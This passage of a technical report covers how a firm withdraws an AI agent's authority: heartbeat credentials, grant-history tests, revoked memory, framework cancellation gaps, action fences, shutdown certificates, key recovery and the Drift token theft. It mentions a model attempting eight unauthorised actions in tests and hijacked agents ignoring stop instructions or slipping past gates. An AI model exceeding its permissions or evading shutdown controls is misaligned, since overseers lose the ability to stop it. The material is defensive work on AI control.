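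If an attacker controls the checker, the firm should revoke all the checker's credentials, even if Purchasing's grant would otherwise keep it running. Liu and colleagues accept that a stolen key calls for a broader revocation. An attacker who expects to lose one grant could also obtain a second one beforehand, and VERA would treat it as independent authority. So the firm should check who created an alternative path, and when, before relying on it.

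### Credentials that need a fresh signature

VERA identifies which agents should lose authority, but services still need a way to refuse their requests. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes credentials that stop working unless the parent agent regularly signs a heartbeat, a short message containing the current period's number. A sub-agent attaches the latest heartbeat to each request and signs the request with its own key. The service checks both signatures and the heartbeat's age using a stored copy of the parent's public key and its own clock, so it doesn't need to contact an issuer.

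When the firm stops the parent, the heartbeats stop too. A sub-agent can keep using the last one until it gets too old, for at most:

maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error

Deochake recommends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and his main example accepts a maximum age of 30 seconds. Suppose the parent signs heartbeat number 100 at second 1,000 and the firm stops it immediately afterwards. The service accepts a heartbeat up to three periods old, so number 100 stays valid until period 103 ends at second 1,040. If the service's clock runs one second slow, the sub-agent can keep working for up to 41 seconds. At the invoice agent's speed of 5 calls a second, it could make 205 calls, compared with 18,000 on a fresh 60-minute token.

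Deochake, of the security company SentinelOne, measured 39.2 seconds against the 40-second bound. He also ran five agents on the language model GPT-4o-mini and stopped the agent in charge of them. With ordinary OAuth tokens, the five made 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for almost an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds before the services refused all further calls. The paper's chart gives heartbeats a score of zero because it counts only calls made after the credentials expired, but the 48 earlier calls could still include a payment.

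The claimed 90-fold improvement compares the 40-second bound with a token that lasts one hour. Compared with a 5-minute token, the improvement would be only 7.5-fold. The heartbeat method still has an advantage when the network fails, because a service can keep refusing old heartbeats without contacting anyone.

In a larger test with 49 agents on four levels, all 48 agents below the top one lost access within 16 seconds of the top agent's shutdown, within the 20-second bound. This works only if a service checks the heartbeats of every level above an agent. If it checked only the direct parent, a middle-level agent that was still running could keep its sub-agents active. Deochake says the number of signatures to check grows with the depth of the hierarchy, but his verification procedure covers only one parent.

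The method may not work as well for removing one sub-agent while its siblings continue. In Deochake's design, the parent stops sending heartbeats to that sub-agent. But every child of the same parent receives the same heartbeat, and the published check does not tie it to a particular child, so a sub-agent that got a copy from a sibling could apparently keep working. To prevent this, the firm would need to revoke that sub-agent's credential separately or give each child a different heartbeat.

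Heartbeats can also stop legitimate work. If the invoice agent crashes or its messages don't get through, its sub-agents lose access within about 40 seconds, as if the firm had revoked them. Deochake calls this unacceptable for critical work. In his simulation, when 10% of messages were lost at random, services refused only 0.15% of legitimate requests. A longer outage is the greater danger. Parents can sign heartbeats in advance to cover an outage, but those heartbeats may keep working after a shutdown. The method gives no protection while a hijacked parent is still signing. If a thief copies the parent's signing key, the firm has to tell every service to stop accepting that key.

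Deochake's design gives each agent only one parent, so it doesn't directly cover the shared document checker. The firm could give the checker two credentials, one tied to the invoice agent's heartbeat and one to a heartbeat from purchasing. If the invoice agent stopped, the checker would lose its access for accounts but keep its access for purchasing. This works only if the checker uses the right credential for each task and services reject the purchasing credential for the invoice mailbox.

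### Why current permissions are not enough

To apply VERA's rule, the firm needs to know who granted what to whom, which a list of current permissions doesn't show. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares systems in which everyone has the same permissions today but the same withdrawal has different results.

In one version of the invented firm, the checker has access to the supplier files only through the invoice agent. In another, the firm has also given the checker access directly. The list of permissions is the same in both, but if the firm withdraws the invoice agent's access, the checker should lose access in the first version and keep it in the second.

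The number of such hidden differences grows quickly with the number of parties. Choi and colleagues imagine a chain in which each party passes a permission to the next, then add shortcuts, which are extra grants that skip over one or more parties. A shortcut gives no one new access while the chain is intact, but it can preserve someone's access after a link breaks. With N parties below the root, there are N(N−1)/2 possible shortcuts, and each can be present or absent. If the invoice agent, its two sub-agents and purchasing formed such a chain, N would be 4, giving six possible shortcuts and 2⁶ = 64 different sets of grants behind the same list of permissions.

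A database can easily store the record of who granted each permission to whom. By Choi and colleagues' formula, a system of N agents with no limit on who may delegate to whom needs about N² bits for each permission, or roughly 125 kilobytes for 1,000 agents. Problems arise when a firm overwrites old grants with a list of current permissions, or relies on an agent to remember the old grants.

The firm also has to decide what happens to the grants an agent has made when that agent loses its own authority. Choi and colleagues describe one rule that deletes these grants and another that keeps them dormant. If the firm keeps them dormant and later restores the invoice agent from its archive, the agent's old grants to its sub-agents become active again. Deleting them is safer, unless the firm wants to restore the agent's delegations along with the agent.

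To test whether language models can handle such cases, Choi and colleagues built pairs of synthetic episodes. The episodes in each pair had the same current permissions, later withdrawal and question, but the right answer was "allow" in one and "deny" in the other. A model scored only if it answered both correctly, so one that always answered "deny" would get zero.

| Test | Models | Information given | Correct pairs |
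|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Qwen3.6, Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Mistral Small 4 | Extract of up to 256 tokens | 0 to 2 of 16 per model |
| | | Extract plus a trusted decision | 15 or 16 of 16 per model |
| | GPT-5.6 | Extract of up to 256 tokens | 0 of 32 |
| | | Full history | 30 of 32 |
| Keeping a record | Qwen3.6 | Its own notes | 57 of 96 |
| | | Exact record of grants | 94 of 96 |
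| | Gemma 4 | Its own notes | 61 of 96 |
| | | Exact record of grants | 88 of 96 |

The extracts for the two episodes in each pair were identical, so no model could have told the episodes apart, and GPT-5.6's score of zero doesn't show that it reasoned badly. With the full history, it usually answered correctly. The open models scored high with a trusted decision, but that decision already contained the answer, so their scores don't show much reasoning.

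In the record-keeping test, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 received events in batches of eight and updated their own notes, which were limited to 1,024 tokens. An exact record of the grants would always have fitted within that limit, but both models did much worse with their own notes. Sometimes the notes were wrong, and sometimes the model gave the wrong answer even though its notes were good enough. Of the 32 pairs that involved expired grants, Gemma 4 wrote notes that passed the checks for 30, but it answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

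These are small tests with artificial histories, and other models may do better. But a firm has little reason to use a language model to track its grants when ordinary software can keep an exact record. The software can also block a wrong decision. In two separate sets of 128 episodes, Qwen3.6 attempted eight unauthorised actions. All eight went through when the system treated the permission check as advice, and none did when it enforced the check before each action.

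### Old instructions in shared memory

A shared agent may also keep following old instructions after it has lost the credentials that came with them. Suppose the invoice agent told the checker that one supplier's invoices need no second approval, and the checker saved this in its memory. Even if the firm cancels every token from the invoice agent, the checker may still apply the rule when it works for purchasing.

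*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested how far a revoked fact spreads among three agents that share a memory. The first agent carried out a task, the reviewing agent answered a separate question about what the policy required, and the third planned the next request. The reviewing agent never saw the first agent's proposal, but it could retrieve the same revoked fact. Agreement between agents rose from 81.7% to 96.3% when the memory also contained the first agent's decision, so a second agent's approval was weak evidence that an action was allowed.

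Filtering revoked records out of the shared memory reduced the spread to 0 of 810 cases. The firm could do the same for the checker if it labeled every saved instruction with who gave it and under which grant. It could then remove instructions from the invoice agent and keep those from purchasing.

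## Why can an agent's actions take effect after it has been stopped?

Suppose the invoice agent sends approved payments to the bank during the day, and the bank holds them for the nightly payment run. At 17:00 the firm ends the agent's process and revokes its access tokens and payment key. At 02:00 the bank pays the suppliers anyway, including one whose payment the head of accounts wanted to stop. The revocation worked, but the bank had checked the payment key when it received the payments and doesn't check it again before sending the money.

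These payments are work in flight, a term for tasks, queued messages, scheduled jobs and prepared transactions that have started but not yet taken effect. Revoking the agent's authority stops such work only if a service checks that authority again before the work takes effect.

### What keeps going without the agent

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang use "carrier" to mean anything that can preserve, pass on or use an agent's authority. Credentials, sub-agents and the items in this table are all carriers.

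| Carrier | Example in the invented firm | Why it outlives the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | Payments waiting at the bank | The bank checked the key when they arrived |
| Timer | A quarterly payment to a landlord | A scheduler starts it whether or not the agent is running |
| Callback | A supplier's website that notifies the accounting system when a credit note is ready | The website already has the address to call |
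| Retry | A failed entry that the accounting system will try again in ten minutes | The accounting system has stored the request |
| Reservation | Money that the bank has set aside for a payment | A later confirmation turns it into a payment |
| Prepared transaction | A batch of entries that needs only a final confirmation | The database checked permission when the agent prepared the batch |

Stopping an agent can even start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. With the heartbeat credentials described above, a missing signal instead makes sub-agents lose access. The firm has to disable such a program before stopping the agent. If the agent supports a service that must continue, a trusted replacement also has to take over first.

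Lu recommends keeping a record of every task that an agent starts, delegates or schedules, stored where the agent can't change it. The shutdown software uses this record to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access, and a separate program then checks for anything that is still running or could restart. If the record has gaps, the firm may have to stop unrelated tasks because it can't tell which ones belong to the agent.

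### Cancelling a task is only a request

Agents often call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. MCP has an extension called Tasks for calls that take a long time, such as one that gathers data and writes a report. Tasks first appeared in the November 2025 version of the standard, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that looks after it. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the extension's specification, allows a tool's server to respond to a call with a task handle, and the client then checks for the result at intervals.

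The client can also ask the server to cancel the task. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the server acknowledges the request with an empty reply and complies when possible, but the task may still end in a state other than cancelled. The acknowledgement therefore shows only that the server received the request.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for passing tasks between agents, is similar. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a technical reference for the protocol, states that a client should expect no more updates about a task after cancelling it, if the agent supports cancellation at all. A payment could still go out after the client cancels the task, without an update.

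These standards guarantee little because a server often can't stop work that it has already passed on. Zhu and Wang point out that the difficulty of stopping a task depends on how far it has progressed. A server can usually discard a task that has only been proposed. An accepted task may have a queue entry that survives a restart. A running task may have given credentials to other programs, and one that is about to finish may do so before the cancellation arrives.

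After cancelling a task, the firm should keep checking for its final status. A task can still have effects even after its status is "cancelled", because it may have started other tasks or sent messages that the server no longer tracks.

### What six frameworks did when told to stop

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the agent's steps and calls its tools. In *Stop Means Stop*, a single-author preprint, Khan (2026) tested what happens in six open-source frameworks when a user cancels a run, a time limit passes, or a paused run resumes.

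The tests used small, fixed workflows with no language model, because the framework handles stopping. In each workflow, a tool wrote a line to a log when its action took effect. A framework failed the cancellation test if the line appeared after the caller had learnt that the run was cancelled. The timeout test worked the same way. In the resume test, a framework failed if an action from before the pause happened again.

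| Framework | Action after cancellation? | Action after timeout? | Action repeated on resume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes on a worker thread, no in asynchronous code | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes, even in asynchronous code | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes on a worker thread | No | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes on a worker thread, no in asynchronous code | Yes | No |
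| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes on a worker thread, no in asynchronous code | No | No |
| CrewAI | Yes | Action happens, then the caller learns of the timeout | Not tested |

In every framework, at least one action took effect after the caller had seen the run cancelled. The outcome depended on how the tool ran, which a person who presses "cancel" can't see. Python programs often hand a slow call, such as a request to a bank, to a worker thread, which runs alongside the rest of the program. Cancelling the run ends the wait for the thread, but the thread still makes the payment. Asynchronous code regularly hands back control, and Python can stop it at those points. JavaScript can't interrupt such code in the same way, which is why LangGraph.js failed where the Python version passed.

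LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework have no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan used Python's instead. CrewAI has one, but it reported the timeout only after the work was complete, so the caller waited past the deadline and the action happened anyway. The OpenAI framework rejects a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, which at least warns the developer.

If a payment request is still running after it is reported as timed out, a clerk who sees the timeout and submits the payment again could easily pay the supplier twice.

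Both versions of LangGraph restart a paused step from its beginning. If the invoice agent pays a supplier and then pauses within the same step, it pays again when it resumes. The LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks avoid this by keeping a record of completed work. Khan also reported a LangGraph fault in which a crash at the same point made a completed step run again on some machines but not on others. Several other developers reproduced the repeated action.

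In the five frameworks that let a person approve an action in advance, the approval step also let some actions through before the person had decided.

These tests show what can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. Khan searched public bug trackers and found six reports from other users of work repeated on resume and two of work that continued after cancellation. He treats these counts as a minimum, since many people would never notice or report the problem. He argues that the names and documentation of these controls lead users to expect more than the frameworks deliver, but leaves it to the developers to say whether each gap is a bug or deliberate. The results apply to particular releases, and later ones may behave differently.

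Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a workflow engine that records each completed step so that work can survive a crash, and found that it solved only part of the problem. When he shut down the program running the workflow and had a new one replay its whole history, the completed action still happened only once. But a tool that overran its time limit still took effect after the caller had seen the timeout, as in LangGraph. Cancellation worked only when the tool regularly reported its progress to Temporal, because Temporal delivers cancellations through those reports. A tool that sent no reports finished its action after the caller had seen the run cancelled. Temporal's documentation describes both behaviours.

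### A check where the action takes effect

A fence is a check that refuses actions made under withdrawn authority at the point where they would take effect. Stopping every thread then matters much less, because a leftover thread can keep computing but can't make a payment.

Khan built such a check, called SoundGate, as a program separate from the agent framework. Before each action, the tool sends the gate the current run's identifier and a key that names the action, such as "pay invoice 2041". The tool acts only if the gate releases the request. Once the firm has cancelled a run, the gate refuses every later request from that run. The gate also refuses any request with the same run and key as one it has already released, so a resumed step can't pay twice.

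In Khan's tests, the gate blocked the late and repeated actions in every framework that had allowed them. When he killed the gate and restarted it from its log on disk, it still rejected requests from the cancelled run.

The key has to stay the same each time the agent retries an action, because the gate can't detect a repeat if the tool generates a new key for every attempt. The gate compares keys only within a run. If runs on Monday and Tuesday both try to pay invoice 2041, the gate releases both payments, so the accounting system still needs its own check for duplicates.

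Even a perfect gate next to the agent would not have stopped the payment at 02:00, because it would have released the request in the afternoon, when the agent still had its authority. A fence has to be at the last point where someone can still prevent the effect, which for the nightly run is inside the bank. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls this point the effect frontier.

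Santos-Grueiro found that real systems can look finished before they reach this point. NATS, a messaging system, can report no stored or pending messages while a program that has already received a message can still publish a result. In Kafka, another messaging system, a request authorised earlier could still add a record after all the servers concerned had applied the revocation. The firm could therefore see another entry appear even after its queue was empty and the revocation was confirmed.

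### Shutting down across several services

The invoice agent uses a mailbox, an accounting system and a bank, and each needs its own fence. Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that coordinates the fences and produces a certificate once no service can accept a new action under the old authority.

The protocol begins with a cut, a single recorded moment at which the firm retires the old authority. Suppose the firm's ledger of grants marks the invoice agent's grant as retired at 17:00:00. In the same transaction, the ledger fixes a list of the services and message channels that the agent's work can reach, and a list of the messages that services have already sent under the grant. The issuer then refuses to create, pass on or widen any authority under that grant. This doesn't yet block actions, so the bank can still accept a payment request that the agent sent at 16:59:59.

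Next, the firm identifies the tasks, messages and reservations that depend on the retired grant. Each needs a record of the grant it uses. A shared sub-agent such as the document checker can continue under purchasing's grant, as long as the system records the switch.

Each service then installs a fence, after which it refuses every request under the old grant. If this takes the bank 10 seconds, its refusals start at 17:00:10. Someone using the agent's key at 5 calls a second could have made up to 50 requests between the cut and the fence. The protocol allows the bank to accept these requests, but it has to issue a receipt for each one it accepts, showing what it accepted and that it did so before the fence. The bank determines this from the order of events in its own log, so its clock doesn't have to match the firm's.

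The services also account for every message between them. Each message has a unique number. The sender records that it sent the message, and the receiver records the message as accepted, refused or expired. Every message on the list from the cut must have exactly one of these outcomes. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, because if one message got lost and another arrived twice, the totals would still match.

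Each service signs a report, and a verifier combines the reports into one of three results:

- **Finished**: every report is complete, every fence is in place, and no task or message remains open.
- **Not finished**: at least one report shows something still open, such as a message with no recorded outcome.
- **Cannot tell**: the verifier knows of nothing open, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.

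The verifier never treats a missing reply or a timeout as proof that work has finished, so the firm may never get a certificate if a service stays unreachable.

Money can also leave after the revocation is "finished", which the head of accounts might not expect. The bank accepted the afternoon's payment before its fence and needs no further permission to send the money, so the protocol counts the payment as already committed. The firm could therefore hold a valid certificate at 17:05 and the money could still leave at 02:00. To stop it, the firm would have to cancel the payment with the bank. If the bank instead checked the grant again at 02:00, the payment would not be committed until that check, and the fence would block it.

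### Why two empty queues can hide a payment

Asking every service whether its queue is empty can miss a request that is still in transit. Suppose the accounting system sends a payment request to the bank at 16:59:58 over a slow network. At 17:00:01 the accounting system correctly reports that it has nothing left to send, and at 17:00:02 the bank correctly reports that it has received nothing. The request arrives at 17:00:03, and if the bank has no fence yet, it accepts the payment.

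Both reports were correct, but neither covered the network between the two services. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, the request's number is on the list from the cut. The verifier can't return "finished" until the bank has recorded an outcome for that number, even if both queues are empty.

Computer scientists faced the same problem in the 1980s when they looked for ways to tell whether a program running on several machines had ended, because they also had to account for messages in transit. Withdrawing authority is different because some programs, like the document checker, may rightly keep running, and a scheduled job may still be able to act after every program has stopped.

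### How far the tests go

Zhu and Wang tested a working version of the protocol on 17 cases, and all 17 produced the outcome they had registered. The most informative cases compare three ways of stopping the same action. A separate process scheduled an action, received a cancellation, acknowledged it, and sent the action anyway.

| What the controller did | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancelled only | 2 of 2 |
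| Made the cut, but installed no fence | 1 of 1 |
| Made the cut and installed a fence | 0 of 2 |

The action was already scheduled in every case, so the fence caused the difference. The fence also worked after a restart and against a process that had loaded its data before the cutoff. The verifier correctly returned "cannot tell" in two cases where evidence was missing.

A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then altered the test records in 44 ways, for example by moving a message to after the cut. They recalculated the checksums so that the records looked intact, but the checker rejected all 44.

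These results show that the software follows its own rules on one computer. No bank, mail provider or other outside service took part, and the "actions" were harmless records in a local file. Some cases have labels such as MCP or A2A, but they didn't run either protocol. Zhu and Wang wrote both the software and the list of correct outcomes. They say that any real service would need its own adapter and evidence.

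The mathematical proof covers every possible sequence of events, but it relies on nine assumptions. One is that the list made at the cut includes every service the agent's work can reach. If the invoice agent had opened an account on a supplier's website without the firm's knowledge, the certificate would not cover orders placed there.

### Services that nobody can certify

To take part in the protocol, a service must offer a way to confirm that old work can't take effect. It could install a fence, list everything still open, or guarantee that old requests expire by a certain time. Many outside services may offer none of these.

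Zhu and Wang show why better monitoring cannot make up for this. A supplier's website might hold nothing more from the invoice agent, or it might hold a delayed order that is waiting to go out. If the website has no fence and provides no information about waiting orders, the firm sees the same thing in both cases. A verifier that returned "finished" would be wrong in the second case, and one that never did so would be needlessly cautious in the first, so the verifier should return "cannot tell".

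The firm can still limit the damage. It could ask the supplier to close the account, or remove the payment card from it so that a late order fails. It could also bar agents from using such services for anything expensive to reverse.

### What it costs to check every action

Fences check every action, but this barely slowed the agent in Khan's test, which used simulated retail customer-service tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. He ran 20 tasks with the gate and 20 without it. The gate released all 20 changes the agent tried to make, with a median delay of 1.1 ms and a maximum of 3.3 ms. The median task took 37.3 seconds with the gate and 37.9 seconds without it, so the delay was too small to distinguish from normal variation. If the invoice agent made one payment for each of its 400 daily invoices, the checks would add less than half a second a day.

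That figure is for a gate on the same computer as the agent. In separate load tests, the median delay was about 7 to 11 ms when the gate saved each decision to disk before replying. With three linked copies of the gate and a simulated network round trip of 10 ms, the median was 21.5 ms. Even that delay would hardly matter for a payment. A bigger drawback is that tools must not act when they can't reach the gate, so if the gate fails, the agent's payments stop until someone repairs it or staff take over the payments.

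The other objection is that some actions may bypass the gate. Khan's results assume complete mediation, which means that every action passes through the gate before it takes effect. Connecting a tool to the gate takes only 22 lines of Python, but a developer has to find every tool that needs connecting, because any tool they miss can run unchecked.

The operating system can reduce this risk by blocking all network connections from the agent's tools except those to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time someone uses it, so the developer finds out. Khan tested this with the five Python frameworks. Blocking connections doesn't cover a tool that acts by writing to a shared file or to memory that another program reads, so these routes need their own restrictions.

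Because other routes are blocked, the fence also doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Zhu and Wang assume that an attacker may control the agent and its sub-agents, ignore a cancellation, start new tasks just before the shutdown and reuse old credentials. Such an attacker could ignore an instruction in the agent's prompt to stop paying suppliers, so the fence has to be in the bank's system or in a program that the agent can't change or bypass.

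### Compensating for what got through

A fence can't reverse an action that took effect before the fence was in place. If the bank has already paid a supplier twice, the firm needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as a refund. The 1987 paper "Sagas" described this approach for long database transactions. A saga is a long transaction split into steps, each with its own compensating action, because the system can't cancel the whole transaction once some steps have taken effect.

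The firm should install the fences before it starts compensating, because otherwise the agent or a leftover retry could repeat a payment that the supplier has just refunded. The firm can then use the receipts from each service to identify which late actions to look at, but it also has to search its older records for mistakes made before the cutoff.

Zhu and Wang treat compensation as a separate process that needs new authorisation, because the old grant is no longer valid. For the duplicate payment, a clerk could ask the supplier for a refund, or the firm could give another agent a grant that only allows it to request one.

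Even when the fence works, the effects of an action's earlier stages can remain. For example, a shop often reserves money on a customer's card first and collects it later. If the fence blocks the collection, the customer can't use the reserved money until the shop or the bank releases it. Khan's gate treats each stage as a separate action and doesn't undo earlier stages when it refuses a later one. The firm therefore has to decide beforehand which stage needs the strictest check and who will release the reservation.

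Some effects have no real compensation. The firm can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the recipient has still read the original. Lu warns that a shutdown can't necessarily undo a change to another organisation's system or recover information that an agent has sent out. The firm needs a fence before actions like these take effect, even if the agent has never misbehaved.

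## How are an agent's accounts, keys and funds brought back under control?

A fence can keep the invoice agent from paying anyone, but it doesn't give the firm back control of its accounts, keys or funds. If an attacker has changed the password on a supplier's website, or the agent held the only copy of a key, the firm is locked out along with the agent. How much the firm can recover depends mostly on which keys it kept when it set up the agent.

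### Root keys and session keys

In the basic design, the owner keeps the root key, which can replace all other keys for an account or identity. The agent gets a session key, which is limited by a cap, a scope or an expiry date, preferably all three. The invoice agent's payment key has a cap of $200,000 a day. The firm could also restrict it to suppliers already on file and let it expire after 30 days. The bank, not the agent, has to enforce these limits. The firm rarely needs the root key, so that key can be stored offline, for example on a device in a safe.

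For recovery, the scope matters more than the cap. A session key must not be able to change the account's password, recovery address or list of keys. If it could add another key, a thief could use it to add their own and keep access after the firm had cancelled the session key.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, describe the same separation in terms of property law and economics. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use privileges she already has. The right is revocable and limited in scope, and it preserves identity, so the agent acts as her representative and does not become a new owner of the account. They favour protecting proxies from platform bans if the proxies meet a certified standard that includes revocability. Whether platforms allow proxies also affects recovery, because if a website offers no separate access for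 agents, a user may share her own login, and the agent could then lock her out.

Alternatively, an intermediary can hold the key and sign for the agent, so the agent never sees it. For example, the agent asks the intermediary's signing program to pay $4,000 for invoice 2041. The program checks the supplier, the amount and the day's total, and signs the payment if all three are within the rules. To remove the agent, the firm revokes the agent's access to the program, and it doesn't have to worry that the agent kept a copy of the key. A hijacked agent can still request any payment the rules allow, so the spending cap is still necessary. The intermediary also becomes a valuable target for attackers, especially if it holds keys for many customers.

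### What a daily cap allows in 36 hours

A cap limits the loss per day, but the total loss depends on how long the misuse goes unnoticed and on how the bank defines a day. Suppose a thief starts using the invoice agent's payment key on Friday at 23:00, and the firm discovers the misuse 36 hours later, on Sunday at 11:00. The table shows the most the thief could take if the agent made no payments of its own in that time.

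| Time | Cap covers any 24 hours | Cap resets at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 23:00 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Saturday, just after midnight | $0 | $200,000 |
| Saturday, just after 23:00 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Sunday, just after midnight | $0 | $200,000 |
| Total by Sunday, 11:00 | $400,000 | $600,000 |

With the midnight reset, the thief gets the first $400,000 in little more than an hour. The total can reach $600,000 even if the misuse starts in the early afternoon, because any 36-hour period that begins after noon touches three calendar dates. More generally, if the misuse lasts D days, rounded up, a thief can take at most D times the cap under the rolling rule and D + 1 times the cap under the midnight rule.

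Faster revocation would hardly change these figures, because the money would already be gone when the firm ordered the bank to refuse the key on Sunday. An alert about unusual payments over the weekend would help more, as would a second limit on the key's total spending. If the key stopped working after $300,000 until a clerk renewed it, the thief could take no more than that under either rule. However, the clerk would have to renew the key every day and a half if the agent regularly spent its full daily cap.

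The bank should also count spending for the account as a whole. If it counts separately for each key, a hijacked agent that can request a second session key can spend another $200,000 a day.

### Replacing the keys

A firm normally recovers an account by replacing its keys. It creates a new key on a computer the attacker can't reach, uses the root key to register it, moves legitimate users to the new key and cancels the old one. In an emergency, the firm should cancel the old key before moving anyone and accept the interruption. Either way, it then applies the authority test to the old key.

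It also has to look for anything the attacker added, such as a second administrator, a recovery phone number or a rule that forwards mail. It should secure email accounts first, since most websites send password resets to them. If the firm changed its passwords on suppliers' websites while the attacker could still read the mailbox, he could reset them again.

An attacker who gets the root key can take the same steps and lock out the firm. The account is only as secure as its weakest recovery method, so an attacker may not need the key if the service's support staff will reset the account for a convincing caller.

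Some keys can't be replaced. In a simple cryptocurrency wallet, the address comes from the key, so a new key means a new address. If the key is stolen, the owner has to move the money to a new address before the thief takes it. Wallets that run as programs on a blockchain avoid this, because the program can accept a new key while the address stays the same.

### Committing to the next key in advance

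If one key both signs messages and approves its own replacement, a thief can replace it before the owner does. KERI (Key Event Receipt Infrastructure), an open design for digital identities, prevents this with a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a piece of data but nobody can feasibly turn back into the data. It works as follows:

1. The firm creates two keys, A and B. It puts A into use and locks B away.
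2. It publishes the public half of A, which others use to check its signatures, and a hash of the public half of B.
3. To replace A, it publishes the public half of B, signs the change with B, and adds a hash for a third key, C.
4. Suppliers compute the hash of B's public half and compare it with the one from step 2. If the two match, they accept B and stop accepting A.

A thief who copies key A from the invoice agent can sign messages as the firm until the firm replaces it. But he can't install a key of his own, because it won't match the published hash.

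This protection works only if the firm keeps B somewhere other than where it keeps A. If both keys were on the same server, a thief could carry out step 3 himself and commit to a next key that only he holds. B would then be useless to the firm, and no senior key exists to overrule him. If the firm loses B, nobody can replace A. KERI reduces both risks by letting an owner commit to several next keys and require, say, two out of three. The suppliers must also receive the change, because any supplier that hasn't seen it will keep accepting A.

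### A period in which a senior key can reverse changes

The AT Protocol, the system behind the social network Bluesky, provides a way to reverse a hostile key change after it has happened. Most of its accounts use did:plc identities, each with a list of up to five rotation keys in order of seniority. Anyone who holds one of these keys can change the account's record, including the list itself. Under the did:plc specification, the holder of a more senior key has 72 hours to reverse a change made with a junior one.

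To reverse a change made with a junior key, the owner signs a new entry with the senior key and attaches it to the last good entry in the account's history. The public directory that stores these histories then voids the junior key's change and everything built on it. This works even if the attacker deleted the senior key from the account's list of keys, because the directory uses the list as it stood before that change.

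Suppose the invented firm used such an identity for its agent, with the root key first and a hosting company's key second. An attacker who gets the second key on Friday at 23:00 can redirect the identity to his own server. If the firm notices on Sunday at 11:00, it has 36 hours left to reverse the change before it becomes final on Monday at 23:00. A patient attacker would therefore act at the start of a long holiday, and the reversal period gives little protection unless somebody watches the record.

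An attacker with the senior key can void a genuine change that the firm made with a junior key in the past 72 hours, or remove the junior keys altogether, and no one can overrule him. A directory outage could also delay the firm's reversal past the deadline.

### Recovery by guardians after a delay

If the firm loses the root key itself, it may still be able to replace it. Some cryptocurrency wallets let the owner name guardians, who can't spend anything but can together replace the owner's key. The firm might choose five, such as two directors, its lawyer, its auditor and a spare device in a bank vault, and require any three to sign a request that names the new key. Once three have signed, a waiting period begins, say 48 hours. If nobody cancels the request in that time, the wallet replaces the old key with the new one.

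If three guardians conspire or an attacker tricks them, the two-day delay gives the firm time to notice the request and cancel it with its current key. The firm can't cancel if it has lost that key, so the guardians should confirm each request with each other through a channel they agreed on beforehand.

But a thief who holds the owner's key can also cancel every legitimate recovery, or replace the guardians with his own. Changes to the list of guardians therefore need a delay too, and a larger group of guardians, perhaps four of the five, should be able to complete a recovery that the current key has tried to cancel. Each of these rules makes it harder for a thief to keep an account but easier for guardians to take one over, and which danger is greater depends on whom the firm trusts.

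Waiting also costs money if a thief is still spending. Suppose the firm has lost its root key and has no other way to cancel the agent's session key. If the theft goes undetected for 36 hours and the guardians then have to wait 48, the thief has 84 hours to spend, and the maximum loss rises to $800,000 under the rolling cap or $1 million under the midnight reset. The wallet can prevent losses during the guardians' wait by letting any one of them freeze payments immediately. A dishonest guardian could then interrupt the firm's payments but couldn't take the money.

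### How companies recovered from the stolen Drift tokens

Salesloft sells software to sales teams. Its Drift product runs chatbots on companies' websites and connects to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Drift was an intermediary of the kind described above because it held access tokens for each company that had connected it.

According to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. This cut Drift's connection to Salesforce for every company that used it, whether or not anyone had misused that company's token.

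According to updates in its *Trust Center*, Salesloft invalidated the affected OAuth tokens for all customers at once by replacing the client keys it managed centrally. An application uses these keys to identify itself to other services. Salesloft could not do the same for connections that customers had set up with an API key, so those customers had to revoke the keys themselves in each service that had issued one.

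The first revocation was also too narrow. Salesloft had at first indicated that only companies with a Salesforce connection were affected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues added that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens and disabled the connection between Drift and Workspace. The new advice was to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised.

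Even a complete revocation would have left some of the damage, because the attackers searched the exported records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for the data service Snowflake. Cancelling Drift's tokens didn't affect these unrelated credentials, so each company had to search its own records and replace what it found. The business software company Workday learned of the problem on 23 August. It disconnected Drift, invalidated the tokens, and began removing related integrations and checking which of its suppliers used Drift.

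On 28 August Salesforce went further and disabled all of Salesloft's integrations, including those of its main sales platform. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), a dated log of the interruption, records that the company had found no evidence of malicious activity in these integrations. Salesforce restored the connection on 7 September, ten days later. The platform itself ran throughout, with these limits:

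| Stopped during the disconnection | Kept working |
|---|---|
| Logging sales activity in Salesforce | Sending emails and making calls from Salesloft |
| Importing records from Salesforce | Importing records from files, email and other services |
| Updating fields between the two systems | Booking meetings and recording calls |
| Deal and forecasting pages | AI agents, using the last data copied from Salesforce |

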